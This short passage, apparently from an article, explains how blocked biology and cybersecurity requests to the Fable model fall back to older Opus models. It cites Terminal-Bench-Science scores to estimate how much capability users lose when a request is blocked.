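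Blocks have become rarer, but the user probably loses more from each one. Blocked biology requests still fall back to Opus 5, as they did in August, but Fable has improved a great deal since then. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's tests and the original Fable 5 scored 24.7%. That difference is within the margin of error, so a scientist whose request fell back to Opus 5 in August may have lost very little on such tasks. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on the same test, about 46 points more than Opus 5. Blocked cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic chose in June.
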